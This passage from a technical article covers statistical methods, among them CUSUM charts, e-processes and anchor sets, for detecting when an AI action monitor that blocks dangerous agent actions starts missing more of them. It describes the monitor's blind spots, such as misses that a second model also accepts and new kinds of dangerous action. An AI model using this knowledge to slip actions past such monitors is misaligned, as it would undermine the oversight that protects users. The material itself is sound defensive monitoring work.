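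If the miss rate doubles from 17% to 34%, the running example has 170 misses among 99,272 approvals instead of 85 among 99,187. The error rate among approvals goes from 0.0857% to 0.171%, and

n = 0.0829² / 0.000856² ≈ 9,400 random approvals

At 2,000 labels a week, that takes nearly five weeks. For stored dangerous actions, the rates are 17% and 34% themselves, so

n = 1.017² / 0.17² ≈ 36 stored cases

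An exact calculation gives only a 73% chance of detection with 36 cases, so 36 is a minimum. The operator would need about 1,000 cases to detect a small deterioration, such as a rise from 17% to 20%.

Testing the monitor on stored cases can reveal changes in the monitor, but not new kinds of danger. If agents started to take an extra 100 dangerous actions a week of a new kind, and the monitor missed 85 of them, weekly misses would double to 170 and the overall miss rate would rise from 17% to 28%. The miss rate on the stored cases would still be 17%.

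As with replays, a store built only from the block log would make any new version look worse. So for the running example, a store of 200 dangerous actions should include about 34 that the monitor missed. Older cases may also lack information that a new monitor reads, such as whether a repository is public. The operator should also hide some cases from the engineers, who might otherwise tune the monitor to them.

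*RADE* (2026), a framework for routing and escalating requests in AI systems, recommends testing every update on a persistent set and a fresh one, and counting how many outcomes changed. This count can reveal changes that don't show up in an overall rate. If a new version catches ten cases that the old one missed but misses ten that the old one caught, the miss rate stays the same although 20 decisions have changed. As with replayed pairs, the operator should subtract from this count the number of outcomes that change between two runs of the old version.

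### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to tell a fault from ordinary variation. A p-chart plots a proportion each week and raises an alarm when it falls outside

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the usual proportion and n is the week's sample size. For 2,000 random approvals, the upper limit is 0.28%, so the alarm goes off at six misses. If the miss rate has doubled, a week has only a 13% chance of reaching six, and the operator will wait about seven and a half weeks on average. The limits also assume a bell curve, which fits rare events badly. An unchanged monitor would reach six misses about once in 120 weeks, when the bell curve suggests once in 740.

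A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up small excesses that a p-chart ignores. Each week the operator adds the number of misses to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance. The total can't fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + misses − 2.5)

The allowance of 2.5 lies between the 1.7 misses expected each week from an unchanged monitor and the 3.4 expected if its miss rate doubles. Four weeks with 4, 3, 5 and 3 misses bring the total to 1.5, 2, 4.5 and 5. An alarm level of 5 would flag this run, while the p-chart would not signal. With that alarm level, the CUSUM chart detects a doubling in about six weeks on average and gives a false alarm about once in three and a half years. It therefore detects the doubling sooner and gives fewer false alarms than the p-chart. The last week in which the total was zero also suggests when the change began, and the operator can compare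 that date with the release history.

Repeating an ordinary significance test every week is a poor substitute for either chart. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so over a year of independent weekly tests the chance of at least one is 93%. Testing after every new label is even worse in the long run, because each additional test can raise another false alarm.

### Betting against "no change"

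An e-process lets the operator check the results as often as it likes. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The operator starts with a wealth of 1, draws stored dangerous cases at random, and after each one multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ × (x − 0.17)

Here x is 1 if the monitor misses the case and 0 if it catches it, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ at 1.205, a miss doubles the wealth and a catch multiplies it by 0.795. If the miss rate is still 17%, the bet is fair, because 0.17 × 2 + 0.83 × 0.795 = 1.

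In a fair game, wealth that starts at 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 20 would make money on average, and the game wouldn't be fair. This is Ville's inequality, and it holds however often the operator checks. If the alarm is raised only when wealth reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%.

| Cases drawn | Unchanged monitor: misses | Wealth | Doubled miss rate: misses | Wealth |
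|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.16 | 7 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.10 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 7 | 0.07 | 14 | 42 |

A doubled miss rate triggers the alarm after about 36 cases on average. But a bet of fixed size loses wealth while the miss rate stays the same. After 100 such cases, the wealth would typically be below 0.001, and the bets would have to recover that loss before they could reveal a later deterioration. One remedy is to divide the starting stake into 52 parts and start a new series of bets with one part each week. The combined bets are still a fair game, so the yearly limit of 5% on false alarms still holds. A new series has to grow by a factor of 1,040 to trigger the alarm on its own, but this takes only about 82 cases once the miss rate has doubled.

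### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

Many companies use an AI judge to score their product's answers and investigate when the average score falls. The score may fall because the product got worse or because the judge became stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these causes with an anchor set, a fixed set of items and human labels. The current judge re-scores the items regularly. Changes in the product can't affect these items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

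Two e-processes run side by side. The main one tests for a fall in the quality of live items, and the other tests for a change in either direction in the judge's scores on the anchors. If only the main process raises an alarm, the verdict is "system", meaning that the product changed. If the anchor process raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the main process (the guard window), the verdict is "judge". The guard window is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of live items, which may set off the main alarm before the anchor alarm.

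Li tested this on rated chatbot answers, in runs of 1,200 items with a change after item 300. The main setting used 200 anchors and re-scored one after every fifth item. In the first test, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. The method identified a judge change in all 60 runs, typically about 500 items, or 100 re-scored anchors, after it happened. With 50 anchors and one re-scored after every 20th item, it identified a judge change in only 4 of 60 runs.

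The first test was partly too easy because the main process detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge could hardly set it off. The second test was harder because Li told the same judge to score more strictly. With a guard window of 300 items, the method attributed the drift to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and to the product in the other 10. With a window of 50 items, it gave 29 wrong verdicts.

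On a second dataset of rated summaries, Li detected the model change in only 50 of 60 runs but correctly identified the stricter prompt as the cause in all 120 of its runs. The prompt had lowered scores more on summaries, so the anchors reacted sooner.

Li also ran the usual alternative, a rolling-window z-test repeated after every new observation, on the same anchor scores. It raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the e-process. A calibrated Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, kept false alarms to 8% but detected the model change in only 8% of runs.

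The figure of 110 correct verdicts needs careful reading, because in half of the 120 runs the product had also got worse, and the rule still counts "judge" as the right answer there. Li chose this rule because a changed judge makes the main alarm untrustworthy, but it means that a real deterioration can go unreported until somebody recalibrates the judge. The method also needs enough anchors relative to the number of live items it samples. With few anchors and heavy sampling of live items, it wrongly attributed a change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs. And because the method pools all anchors, it may miss a change in the judge that affects only one topic.

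Action monitors differ from Li's judges in two ways. First, every item contributes to the average quality scores Li measured, but nearly all of a monitor's approvals are of harmless actions and provide no information about its miss rate. An anchor set for a monitor therefore has to contain many dangerous actions. Second, Li's judge does the measuring, whereas reviewers or a second model test the action monitor. An operator can give the same anchors to the monitor, the reviewers and the second model. If only the reviewers' labels change, the monitor's miss rate may not have changed.

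### Two attempts at maintaining a judge

Netflix audits its judge each week on a sample of about 300 explanations. Kong and colleagues fix the proportions of explanations that the judge passed at once, passed after revision, and rejected, so that weeks are comparable. They sample new titles more heavily because changes are likely to show there first. They compare the judge with human raters on the whole sample and again on the new titles alone. An alert leads to a revised rubric, which a person must approve, and Netflix keeps the old rubric in case it needs to revert.

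No alert fired during the five-week trial, so the automatic response has never run on live traffic. The judge may have been stable, but five weeks without an alert don't show how large a change the audit would detect. The reviewers found recurring problems that the agreement scores hadn't revealed, such as comparisons between stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural backgrounds. For an action monitor, 300 labels would be too few to measure misses, since 300 random approvals from the running example would include a miss only about a quarter of the time. Reading those approvals could still reveal gaps in the policy.

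In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) changed the traffic but kept the judge's model fixed. Their judges scored customer service conversations for bias, toxicity and inappropriate personalisation, and an automatic procedure revised the prompt as human scores arrived. After 214 of 500 items, they abruptly changed the mix of good and bad conversations.

Revised prompts beat the original before the change, but afterward all twelve combinations of judge and revision method lost some of their advantage. In one set of runs, a method that rewrites the scoring rubric had 59% less error than the original prompt before the change, 11% more after it, and 39% less by the end. Every method eventually beat the original again, though most didn't regain their earlier lead. Revising the prompt in response to recent errors usually worked better than revising it on a schedule. The most responsive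 setting reduced average error on a five-point scale from 0.53 to 0.47 points for one method and from 0.59 to 0.49 for another.

The experiments used one dataset with three repetitions, and correct scores arrived immediately. The most responsive setting needed only 20 labels to trigger a revision, whereas an action monitor's operator would typically find no misses in 20 random approvals. The temporary losses are still relevant to monitors, because a prompt that fixes last month's misses may suit next month's traffic less well. The operator should therefore test a revised prompt on older cases and a fresh sample before using it.

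### Alarms that need no labels

Some methods try to detect errors without human labels by looking for disagreement between models. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures how unlikely the first model's answer is according to a second model, or how uncertain the second model's predictions are as it reads that answer. On benchmarks of factual questions and mathematics, this identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did. The method takes little compute and can catch errors that the first model made with high confidence.

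For an action monitor, the second model's flags on approved actions could serve the same purpose. Take the second model from the earlier examples, which recognises 90% of misses and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless approvals:

| What happened | Approvals flagged in a week |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 176 |
| Miss rate doubled, second model recognises 90% of the new misses | 252 |
| New agent's style doubled the second model's false alarms | 275 |
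| Miss rate doubled, second model accepts all the new misses | 176 |

The number of flags alone can't show whether the monitor has got worse or stayed the same. Checking it against a second model from another company may not help much, because the two models may make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found that the correlation between leading models' errors barely changed on one of their two benchmarks after they adjusted for how difficult each item was for weaker judges.

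*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows how disagreement between judges can prove, by logic alone, that at least one of them is faulty. In its example, two judges chose the better of two answers, or a tie, for 25 pairs. One declared 10 ties and the other 3. Their counts of each verdict were so different that no set of correct answers would make both judges right more than half the time on every kind of verdict. An alarm based on this reasoning is never false if the questions have correct answers, but it can't identify the faulty judge, and it doesn't go off when both judges make the same mistake. Similarly, 176 disagreements between a monitor and a second model prove that the two made at least 176 errors between them, but all of those errors could be the second model's.

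A more elaborate method, from *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), compares a classifier with slightly altered versions of itself. It measures how strongly the versions disagree on familiar data and raises an alarm when they disagree unusually strongly on new data. With batches of 50 unlabeled cases, it detected 99% of failures on tissue images from other hospitals and 69% on heart disease data, though the heart disease results varied widely between runs. It raised few alarms on later hospital records where the patients had changed but the classifier's accuracy had hardly fallen.

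This method assumes that performance fell because the inputs changed. If a new policy forbids something that was previously allowed, approvals that used to be correct become misses, even though the inputs can look exactly the same. Nguyen and colleagues say on their project page that the method doesn't yet work for models that classify through a prompt, as a typical action monitor does. An operator should use label-free signals to decide where to collect human labels, and calculate the miss rate from those labels.

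### A weekly routine

The operator in the running example can combine these methods within its budget of 2,000 human labels a week. The second model first reads every approval, and people then label, without seeing either model's verdict:

| Cases | Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals that the second model flagged | about 180 | Finds most of the misses |
| Random sample of the other approvals | 1,450 | Finds misses that both models accept |
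| Random blocked actions | 200 | Estimates catches and false blocks |
| Reviews with no verdict | 120 | Shows how many were dangerous |
| Old cases, mixed in unmarked | 50 | Reveals changes in reviewers' standards |

If the second model flags many more than 180 approvals, people can label a random sample of them and weight the results.

The monitor also judges 100 stored dangerous cases a week, drawn at random with replacement from a set of 200, which takes no new human labels. The operator should set the baseline by running the monitor on all 200 several times, because its answers may vary between runs. The second model judges the same 200 cases, so that the operator notices if that model starts to flag more or fewer of them.

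Three rules cover the miss rate:

1. **Stored cases.** The operator runs the e-process with the weekly stakes described above and raises an alarm when total wealth reaches 20. A doubled miss rate will usually trigger it within a week or two.
2. **Known dangerous actions.** The operator divides the confirmed misses among flagged approvals by those misses plus the estimated number of dangerous blocks. This is normally about 76 out of 491, or 16%, and the alarm limit is 21%. A rise in the true miss rate from 17% to 25.5% would trigger the alarm in nearly nine weeks out of ten, if the second model still recognises the same share of misses.
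3. **Unflagged approvals.** Three misses within four weeks raise an alarm, where about 0.5 would be normal. If 85 misses a week of a new kind slipped past both models, this rule would detect them within four weeks about 90% of the time.

Together, the three rules would give a false alarm about once every two years if actions were independent. Because actions are not independent, the operator should widen the limits to match how much its own past weeks varied. False blocks need no separate rule, because doubling them would add about 400 blocks to the usual 813, and the operator could confirm the cause from the sample of blocked actions.

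Each alarm needs a planned response. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses its response using an upper bound on the current error rate, calculated from a small random sample of labeled cases. While the bound stays below a set threshold, the system makes only corrections that need few resources. If the bound exceeds the threshold, the system stops relying on the model's answers and moves towards restoring an old version or retraining, with a minimum wait between such drastic steps.

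In the running example, suppose no misses are found in four weeks of unflagged approvals. By the rule of three, there could be as many as 51 misses a week, so the miss rate could be as high as 23%. An operator that tolerates at most 25% could continue using the monitor.

| Alarm | First response |
|---|---|
| Stored cases | Check for a changed model, prompt or parser, and restore the last good version |
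| Known dangerous actions, stored cases normal | Check the second model and the reviewers, then compare agent versions, tools and session lengths |
| Unflagged approvals | Read the misses, add them to the store, and block that kind of action until the monitor handles it |
| Reviewers or second model changed | Relabel part of an earlier week before trusting the new miss rate |
| More reviews without a verdict | Fix the fault, then recalculate the week's rates |

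Handing the monitor's decisions back to users is a risky fallback. Anthropic's testers caught so few of the planted commands that even a badly degraded monitor might do better than a tired user. Restoring an earlier version of the monitor or blocking one kind of action is safer.

Before a planned update, the operator should run the old and new versions on all 200 dangerous cases and on about 2,000 harmless ones, enough to detect a doubling of the false block rate four times out of five. After the update, the charts and the e-process start again from a new baseline. The operator should set that baseline by comparing the new version with both the previous version and the original validation figures. Otherwise, a monitor that gets slightly worse with every release could pass each check while its miss rate climbs from 17% to 34%.
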